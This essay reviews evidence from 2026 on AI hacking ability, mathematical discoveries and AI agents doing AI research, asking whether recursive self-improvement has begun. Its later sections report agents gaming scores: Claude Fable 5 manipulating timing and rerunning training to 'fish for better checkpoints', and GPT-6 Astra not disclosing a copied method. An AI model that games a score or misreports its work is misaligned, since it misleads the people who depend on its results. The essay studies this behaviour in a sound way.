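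AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, the training and filters that make them refuse to help with attacks. Safeguards greatly affect what a member of the public could do with the models, but they matter much less here because a model that refuses to attack a network may still have the ability to do so.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard challenges, its success rate was 39%, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

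### Seven months ahead of trend

In a review published in June, Epoch AI examined whether Anthropic had exaggerated when it described Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them exploit tests, into a cybersecurity version of its Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

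According to the review, the gain in discovering flaws was much less certain. Anthropic had given selected organizations up to $100 million in credits to search their own software with the model, so searching increased at the same time as the model's ability. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

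This fits only loosely with the idea that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result. Epoch AI had no good benchmark for discovering flaws because models had nearly reached the ceiling on existing benchmarks, so the gain in discovery may have been large but hard to measure. Discovery and exploitation also support each other. Users reported few false alarms from Mythos Preview overall, and Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit shows that the flaw is real.

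A single jump like this would point to a self-sustaining loop only if the lead kept growing in later models.

There are some signs that the pace has risen. AISI measures cyber time horizons the way METR does for software, and in November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year, and that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat that trend. But AISI dates the faster trend from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, so the new training method may explain it. AISI also found that the measured pace of improvement among the best models changes when agents can use more computing during a test.

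High scores on tests that use old flaws should be treated with particular caution. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the old ones from its training data. The 39% is more relevant to self-improvement, because an AI system doing original research could not rely on having seen the answer.

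### Why an AI researcher might worry

Zero Energy is the best evidence from cybersecurity for a link with AI research. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. It had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges. Apart from the subject matter, that list fairly describes a research engineer's work. In a typical run, the models worked this way for 15 to 43 hours without anyone telling them when they had gone wrong.

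Some of the work inside AI companies closely resembles hacking, because finding the one setting that breaks a system is much the same task whether the aim is to repair the system or to get into it. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

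Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely from brilliant new ideas. If that is right, a model with the persistence and software skill to solve Zero Energy already has much of what AI research needs, even if it never learns to choose research directions.

The range results also undercut an earlier reason for doubt. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggested that the new models' value in security might depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people directed and checked them. Six months later, two models needed no direction once they had a goal. People who expect research judgement to remain a human task for long should take into account how quickly this changed.

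### What an attacker can get wrong

An attacker can make many mistakes and still succeed if each one is easy to notice and recover from. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and each try at a step has a 50% chance of working. With one try per step, the chance of finishing is about one in four billion. With up to ten tries per step, it is 97%. The improvement comes from being able to see that a try has failed and make another, without any better judgement.

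Research decisions often lack that signal. Suppose a project depends on 20 decisions about which results to believe, and the researcher is right 90% of the time but learns of an error only at the end. The chance of getting all 20 right is 12%. To match the attacker's 97%, the researcher would have to be right about 99.85% of the time.

Trying again also costs far more in AI research. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 1,152 chip-days in the earlier example of a noisy training experiment would cost about $55,000, enough for roughly 330 typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

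The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because a research programme does not need most of its ideas to be good. Human researchers discard most of theirs, and a single valuable method can make up for a hundred failures. But the programme does need a reliable way to decide which small results to trust and which changes to put into an expensive training run. A model that proposed mostly bad ideas could still speed up research if a person or a machine filtered them well.

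Hacking also differs from research in what counts as success. A real attack can succeed through an unintended way in, but a model that gets a high score in research by exploiting the scoring has discovered nothing and may mislead the people who rely on it. The habit of looking for loopholes, which helps in hacking, could therefore make a model worse at research. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

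An attacker also starts with an existing network, whose machines and software limit where to look, whereas someone searching for a better training method does not know whether there is one to find. This difference is smaller for Zero Energy than for the older ranges, because AISI had not planted a route and could not promise the models that one existed, but the models still did not have to decide what was worth looking for.

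Active defenders would make hacking a better test of judgement, because mistakes could get the attacker caught. The table shows results for the same 32-step attack if each failed try carries a 2% chance that a defender notices and shuts the attacker out.

| Chance that a single try works | Success with no defender and unlimited tries | Success with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 93% |
| 50% | 100% | 53% |
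| 10% | 100% | 0.5% |

A careful attacker and a clumsy one both eventually get into a network with no defender, so success there does not distinguish them. An attacker facing a defender has to choose its actions well. AISI's April report announced plans for ranges with live monitoring and incident response. If a model reliably solved one of those ranges, that would be better evidence about AI research than another success on an undefended network, however well hardened.

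### How general is the skill?

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* summarizes AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. If so, success on a cyber range is evidence of gains that also affect AI research. If developers had instead produced hacking ability by training on attacks, that success would be little evidence of progress in anything else.

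A developer could check whether a model's hacking ability comes from training on hacking by training two versions, one with material about cyberattacks and one without, and giving both the same hacking test. If the model trained without the material still had most of the ability, that would count against the simplest version of the weak-evidence claim, which is that models hack well because AI companies trained them to. The comparison would be imperfect, because a filter can miss some of the material and ordinary programming manuals contain a lot about how software fails.

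Even if hacking ability reflects a general skill, that skill might not include research judgement. A model trained on a wide range of checkable tasks could get better at both programming and hacking without getting any better at choosing research problems or interpreting noisy experiments.

If a general cause produced both the proofs and the exploits, the exploits would be more relevant to AI research but would add less new information. Someone who has already taken the proofs into account should therefore not give the exploits full weight.

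OpenAI's safety ratings offer a more direct comparison because they cover cybersecurity and self-improvement separately. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, but none reached High in self-improvement. The most capable, GPT-5.6 Sol, could find flaws and pieces of exploits, but in OpenAI's tests it did not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without help. AISI's later result on Zero Energy is consistent with that assessment.

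This supports the weak-evidence claim, since a model can evidently be very good at hacking without being very good at AI research, even by OpenAI's fairly modest standard. But the two scales have no common unit, and GPT-5.6 might have only narrowly missed the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI also makes both judgements itself. The ratings show that one ability can cross its threshold before the other, but not how long the second takes to follow.

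OpenAI has rated the next models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, higher for cybersecurity, at the top level, Critical. AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. A model is Critical if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The implications for AI research depend on the same models' self-improvement ratings. If those are still below High, hacking ability would have pulled further ahead of research ability, which would strengthen the case for treating it as a separate skill. A rise to High would suggest that the two abilities improve together, with research one level behind.

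For now, hacking ability is good evidence for the second of the four claims that people call recursive self-improvement, that AI helps its developers. A model that can work on an unfamiliar network for 15 hours can surely do useful engineering at an AI company. Hacking ability is much weaker evidence for a self-sustaining loop, because it doesn't measure how quickly ideas get harder to find or how far labour can replace computing power.

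### Danger without a loop

Hacking ability can do serious harm even if it has no bearing on self-improvement. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a clear increase in these attacks since September, mostly because attackers could combine existing hacking software with cheap, capable models. The agency found that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The attacks required neither original research nor the best available models.

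The danger also does not require anyone to intend an attack. Martin (2026) recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes how every organization should calculate risk, and this warning holds whether r is 0.4 or 3.6.

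## Public records of discovery in security, mathematics and algorithms

A proof or a break-in shows that a model can make one discovery. If AI is speeding up discovery as a whole, the totals should rise too, with more flaws reported, more conjectures settled and more records broken than in earlier years. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham, one of the economists behind the model of self-sustaining acceleration, and Nate Rush looked for such a rise in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*

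Cunningham and Rush plotted all the dated public series they could find and looked for changes of slope. They marked January 2026 as the point where the effects of AI might start to show. They counted any advance in public knowledge, whether made by people, AI or both. This method picks up the work of people who work faster with AI but don't mention it, which a list of AI's announced successes would miss. But it can't show what caused a change of slope. AI agents collected the data and did the analysis. Cunningham and Rush audited the results, but expect that some mistakes remain.

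Public records show a sharp rise in reported software flaws, a likely rise in solved mathematical problems, and no clear rise in improvements to algorithms. The last finding is the most directly relevant to self-improvement, because better algorithms are much of what AI research produces.

### Software flaws

METR's figures for 2026 cover only part of the year, so the table also shows them as a yearly rate. OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library.

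| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 18, possibly 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 26 |

The US government's database of flaws in all kinds of software had also matched its 2025 total by early August.

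AI gets much of the credit at the two small projects and very little at Firefox and Microsoft. The credits probably understate its role, since people who report a flaw don't have to name their tools. But some of the rise may come from companies that were worried about AI attackers and paid for more conventional searching.

Danger does not necessarily grow as fast as the number of known flaws. METR found that serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. cURL is an exception, because its flaws above the lowest grade of severity rose from 2 to 14, but only 3 of those 14 carried an AI credit. The security company VulnCheck reported that the number of known flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers had used grew by 10%. Attackers may catch up, since they sometimes take years to exploit a flaw, but many of the new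 flaws may not be worth their time. Counting improvements to AI systems would have the same weakness as counting flaws, because a hundred tiny improvements can add up to less than one large one.

### Mathematics before and after the autumn

Mathematicians posted 377 combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July. The monthly average for 2025 was 368, so nearly all of the growth came between January and July.

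Papers are a poor measure of discovery, and their content showed little sign of change before then. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined about 70,000 papers from several sciences and found no increase in theorems per paper. He also had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs. Errors were at least as common in 2025 as in earlier years, and perhaps more common. Some were algebra mistakes that an AI reviewer could easily have caught, which suggested to Brand that many authors were not using AI even to check their work.

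Lists of open problems are a better guide, because somebody chose the problems before AI could solve them. METR looked at five such lists and found three problems that people had solved with AI's help in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge and Claude disproved in three or more dimensions. The other two came from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems, of which just under two a year had previously been solved. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős showed a clearer rise in the rate of solutions, but METR had to guess many of the dates, and the rise began in 2024, when AI is unlikely to have caused it.

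In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an older study by AI Impacts, found that notable conjectures have had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half are still open a century after they are proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about 0.7 of every 100 open conjectures a year. djbinder's figures imply a similar baseline of fewer than one a year before 2026, but a yearly rate of 64 in the latest six months. The two lists differ, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its data, but no plausible correction would remove a rise of about seventyfold.

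The ranking also partly addresses the concern that AI companies pick problems to suit their models, because it depends on what mathematicians had been writing about. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI has therefore not succeeded mainly by finding counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes do by brute-force search.

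OpenAI's October release gives some idea of how such a rise was possible. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results, of which 63% were full solutions. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems. By the time the paper was written, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000 including the failures. A 6% success rate is excellent when there are thousands of problems to choose from and it doesn't matter much which ones get solved.

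Aaronson, whose *The Mathocalypse* described the new Fourier transform method, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he had no doubt that some of the ideas would be useful once people understood them.

### Algorithms with little sign of change

METR's third group contains seven series on algorithms, and one of the best for detecting a change is the series on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Testers play each development version against the same old version 20,000 times on the same kind of machine, so any gain comes from the software. Between 2013 and 2026, Stockfish gained about 675 points on the Elo scale, the usual chess rating, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. A language model is credited in only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

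Some of the other series get new entries so rarely that a change was unlikely to show by August. Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and planning problems, has one release a year. The releases from 2022 to 2025 were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster than the ones before, and METR had no 2026 release to add. The exponent for matrix multiplication improved six times between 2011 and 2024. At that rate, the chance of no improvement in any given seven months is about three in four, and it would still be well over half if the rate had doubled. The Hutter Prize, for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia, had no new record after October 2023, and METR judged it too sparse to use.

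That leaves four series with enough data to be informative: Stockfish, a public library of planning problems called MIPLIB, and two contests to train a small AI model as fast as possible. MIPLIB's largest waves of improvement came in late 2019 and early 2020. All four series are flat or unclear, which is some evidence that AI had not transformed the search for better algorithms by the summer, though weaker evidence than seven such series would be.

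### Racing to train a small model

In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until it predicts unseen web text to a fixed standard. The fastest time wins. The CIFAR-10 speedrun is the equivalent for image models, which train on a single chip until they correctly label 94% of a set of small photographs.

These contests are the closest public equivalent to AI research, because contestants do much of what an AI company's training team does. They redesign the network, change the rule that adjusts its weights (the optimizer), and rewrite the code that runs on the chips. Some of their ideas have also worked at full scale. Muon, an optimizer from the nanoGPT contest, was used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

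In April, METR (2026) reviewed the 77 nanoGPT records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. The records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR attributed most of the gain, about 21-fold, to shallow or moderate changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting. The early records mostly used ideas from published research, but a third of those after the first 20 used ideas invented for the contest.

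Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged none of them deep, though one agent did find a bug that people had missed for months: the program had been silently ignoring a setting. According to the list of records in Brunborg (2026), *N-gram hinted language modeling*, the four cut the time by between 0.5% and 1.3% each, and by just under 4% together. They made up about a tenth of the records set between the first and the last of them, but contributed about 7% of the progress. METR warns that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

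The records also leave out the failures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that two of the most active contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Based on their accounts and a model's figures, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours. At that rate, the 33-fold gain that contestants had reached by July would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Nobody has a comparable total for the agents. METR adds that people report successful agent runs more readily than unsuccessful ones.

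By August, AI had been credited a fifth time in the nanoGPT speedrun, and METR could not tell whether progress had accelerated. The record had improved little from January to August 2025 and steadily since September. Contestants may have been using AI without saying so, but *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists many separate causes for the drop in the record time that autumn. It roughly estimates that about two thirds of the seconds saved came from changes to the model and its training, and the rest from faster code. On CIFAR-10, an AI system from the company Hiverge held the newest acknowledged record, 23% below the previous 2.59 seconds, which was a good result but not an unusually large improvement for the contest.

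Jerry Tworek, an AI researcher whom METR quotes, considered how little all the computing used on nanoGPT had produced and concluded that "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead". The record then fell further in a few weeks than it had in the previous year and a half. Between January 2025 and METR's August study, no contestant cut the time by more than about 8% in one step. One new record cut it from 67.6 seconds to 39.9 by combining a different optimizer, less precise arithmetic and a large table of word sequences. On October 28, Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds.

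His method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle during training, to build an index of which words tend to follow each short sequence of words in a large collection of text. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them, so it no longer has to memorize phrases that may appear only once or twice in training.

The record time fell from about 82 seconds in July to 6.7 seconds, a 12-fold gain that would have taken nearly four years at the pace from January 2025 to July 2026. METR's verdict on this series is therefore out of date, but the jump is poor evidence of a self-improving loop. Brunborg presents the method as his own, and a record time doesn't measure how much AI helped the person who set it. Two large steps are also too few to tell whether the next will come sooner.

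It is also unclear how much the method would help a large model, which sees far more text and can memorize common phrases without an index. Conversely, the contest could undervalue ideas that help larger models more, a pattern that *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also describes.

### Why the fields differ

METR suggests four possible reasons for the uneven pattern: spending, difficulty, data quality, and secrecy. These reasons have very different implications for self-improvement.

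If the difference is due to spending, AI research could speed up as soon as AI companies put enough money into it, and they have a strong reason to. Spending probably explains some of the rise in reported flaws, since Anthropic offered credits for the search. It is a less convincing explanation for algorithms. METR notes that in January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. If a small budget was enough for that, other people could have done the same on many more problems. METR expected a large effect on the overall pace and calls its absence a puzzle.

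Perhaps improving algorithms is harder for AI. Checking the results isn't the difficulty, at least in these contests. At $2 per chip-hour, an 82-second nanoGPT run costs about 36 cents, so a hundred runs to confirm a small gain would cost about $36.

A more likely difficulty is that speedrun contestants can't choose their target. Someone looking for security flaws can move on to another program, and OpenAI's model could fail on more than nine tenths of its problems and still produce a historic result. In a speedrun, everyone works on the same short program, and each new idea has to improve it beyond what all the earlier ones achieved. An AI company improving its next model is in much the same position, because it can choose which part to work on but can't swap the whole problem for an easier one. This is a good reason to expect the rate of solved conjectures to overstate how much the same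 models would help AI research.

Brunborg's record complicates this explanation because it shows that the contest was far from exhausted. A sixfold gain was still available after more than two years and nearly 100 records. Dozens of people and several AI systems had been improving the record by a percent at a time, and the large gain came from asking what the idle processors could do. Choosing that question took research judgement. If agents began to find gains of that size without direction, that would be strong evidence for near-term self-improvement. So far, the best of 18 models tested on a related contest has closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

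Difficulty may also reflect what developers have trained their models to do, in which case it could change fast. The evidence of acceleration in mathematics was weak in August but overwhelming less than four months later. The August record was a very poor guide to AI's lasting limits in mathematics, and the flat series for algorithms may be a poor guide to its limits there too.

The data could make the fields look more different than they are. Errors in dates make a change in slope harder to see, and the series measure different things. Eight times as much searching might find eight times as many flaws, which would match the rise at cURL. In the growth equation, with λ at 0.6, the same increase in effort would make an algorithm improve only about 3.5 times as fast. A speedup of that size should still be easy to see in a series as regular as Stockfish's, so differences in measurement can't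 be the whole explanation.

Secrecy is the hardest of the four to rule out. A company gains prestige by publishing a proof, and it has to report a security flaw to get it fixed. But a cheaper way to train a model is most valuable while competitors don't have it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI chose which efficiency gains to announce, and they may have kept others secret.

Companies can also limit how much their public models help with AI research. METR quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which describes measures that make the public model less effective at developing frontier language models, including the software for large training runs. An outsider who enters a training contest may therefore have a weaker assistant than the company's own researchers.

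Secrecy does not explain Stockfish's steady progress, since an AI company would gain little by hiding a better chess program. That progress is modest evidence that AI's success with proofs and software flaws did not quickly carry over to algorithms in general, unless hardly anyone tried to apply AI to them. The public record is much weaker evidence about the algorithms used to train AI. If a self-improving loop had begun inside a company, its best discoveries would probably be secret, and the public series could look just as they did in August.

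## Experiments in which AI agents do AI research

Outsiders can test whether AI agents can make the kinds of discoveries that AI companies keep secret. They give an agent a research problem, some chips and a deadline, then compare its work with what people achieved. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments, agents far outdid people on some problems and produced unpublishable work on others. The results depended largely on how much people had settled before the agents started.

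### When people set the goal and the score

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

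Claude is clearly better than people at this task, at least over a working day. But the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The code for a company's largest training runs has much less room for improvement, because engineers have already tuned it. Like writing proofs, the task also suits trial and error unusually well.

In another Anthropic project, Claude agents also designed the experiments. They worked on a problem from AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to do. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

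share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers' method would bring the strong model to 64.6% and the agents' method to 79.4%.

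If each person worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long, though they cost only about $22 an hour. More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as it would need to for a self-improving loop. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Those rules required the correct answers, which people would not have when supervising a system that knows more than they do.

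### Loopholes in the score

An agent can also raise its score without doing what people wanted, as happened in a test based on the CIFAR-10 speedrun, a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Testers ran Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five times each, without internet access and with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

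The starting point was the 1.98-second record set by Hiverge's AI system. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it, so the testers gave them an older, slower program, which the models improved mainly by shortening the training. Fable cut the record by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds, by training first on shrunken images and later on full-size ones. A 24-by-24 image has just over half as many pixels as a 32-by-32 one, so the early steps need much less computing.

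People often use this trick with larger images, but it had not appeared in the public CIFAR-10 records. Fable used it in four of its five runs. Opus 4.8 listed the idea in one run but never tried it, because it wrongly believed that an existing program already worked that way.

The timing software measured a 22% improvement from Fable, almost three times the real one. In its best run, Fable moved some of the preparation to before the clock started and added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool. In other runs, it resubmitted nearly identical programs, hoping to get a faster machine. It often turned to such tricks after it declared its work complete and the test software prompted it to continue. Fable used the word "genuine" only for its other speed-ups, so it could apparently distinguish them from the tricks.

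The testers had to go through the solutions by hand and rerun them 200 times to find the real gain. An AI company that automated its research would face the same problem.

### Telling a real gain from luck

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment whose rules closed several such loopholes in advance. The company ran 18 models a total of 153 times on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Each run had eight chips and no internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

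| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Days taken | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable made half of its gain on the first day and needed more than a week for the other half. Its best run used about $3,300 worth of chip time, at $2 per chip-hour. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the most promising one, so a typical run would have done worse.

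To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times and beat the target by a margin that chance would produce only about once in a thousand tries. The instructions slightly overstated the random variation between training runs. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agents measured this variation themselves, and those runs tended to get better results. In 42 agent runs, they also discovered that results vary much less between training runs with the same random starting point. Comparing two methods from a shared starting point let them detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

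Nearly all the models had similar ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or because their own code had crashed. Stronger models retested borderline ideas and retried failed ones after the rest of the method had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but improved them together.

Deciding which results to believe and which ideas to retry is a modest kind of research judgement. The experiment is therefore evidence against the view that models succeed at checkable tasks only by making more attempts. When Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments, Fable and Opus 5 still led. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the agents knew that a better method existed, which researchers usually don't know.

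### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to compare its models' research judgement with that of its own researchers. It reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took an unproductive detour. Several Claude models saw the work up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal was better than what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

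This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Suppose a researcher chooses well 90% of the time and a model only 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the researcher has chosen badly, the model still chooses well 60% of the time, so it would win most of these comparisons despite having much worse judgement overall.

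The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because the models were tested on the same moments. It amounts to about 17 more wins out of 129, only slightly more than chance could easily produce. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions to see what resulted, and a Claude judge may also favour Claude models' style of reasoning.

### One model trains another

One example from OpenAI comes closer to literal self-improvement. In July 2026, the company announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training turns a model that only predicts text into a useful assistant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a prompt that left many details open. Sol had to find the right settings, choose chips, start the training and check that it was running correctly.

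OpenAI's Jason Liu later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol adapted them to Luna, a smaller model. He estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers an extra two weeks. Such a large saving, up to four person-weeks of expert work, clearly supports the claim that AI helps its developers. It is much weaker evidence for a self-sustaining loop, because Sol did not devise the recipe and Luna is not a better successor to Sol.

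### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's October 2026 study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tested whether agents could come up with a better recipe themselves. Epoch chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), and asked agents that had not seen it to find something as good.

In the usual reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns only whether each attempt passed or failed. Many tasks also produce text explaining why an attempt failed, such as an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, which improves on the usual method by turning that text into much more detailed guidance for training, without needing a second model as a teacher.

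GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar training times. Sol also seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Fable's method brought no improvement.

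Both models reported better results than these. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). If random variation typically shifts a result by 0.3%, the best of ten identical runs will on average look about 0.46% better than a typical one. That is more than four times the real 0.1% improvement in the earlier example of a noisy experiment.

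The agents fell far short even though they had a numerical score to improve, so being able to check the result was not enough. Knowing the published method, SDPO, was not enough either. While Epoch was finishing the study, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Even when Epoch gave the original Fable 5 the text of the paper, it scored below the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

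But the comparison is harsher than it looks, because SDPO is a single invention that worked well enough to publish. Many competent human teams with 3,000 chip-hours would also have failed to match it. A fairer test would give several human teams the same task and the same chips. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score, although the same model did best in Prime Intellect's experiment.

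### Answering an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) went further than Epoch's experiment by not giving agents a specific number to improve. The study used two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent received a central research question from each paper and had to write its own paper on it. The human researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

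One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it started with. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for renting chips, and full web access.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. But the agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty chip setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 collaborators beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

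The trouble came afterwards, and Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what a publishable result requires | They drew broad conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked datasets |
| Uncreative responses to problems | When reviews exposed a weak experiment, they mostly narrowed their claims or added caveats |
| Failure to abandon a dead end | One agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never looked for another, with more than 100 hours left |
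| Poor sense of time and money | One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5; both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent |
| Drifting from instructions | They ignored rules about exploration time and the length of the paper |

The agents could also get reviews from their own AI reviewer. It never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later, though it mixed them with minor ones. If AI could reliably judge research, developers could use its verdicts as a reward in training, and open-ended research would become more like a checkable task. This experiment can't show whether AI can do that, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

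Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the agents' own AI reviewer also rejected the drafts, so human prejudice is an unlikely explanation. Conference reviewing is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, one would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, but scores of 1 and 2 are too low for that noise to matter much.

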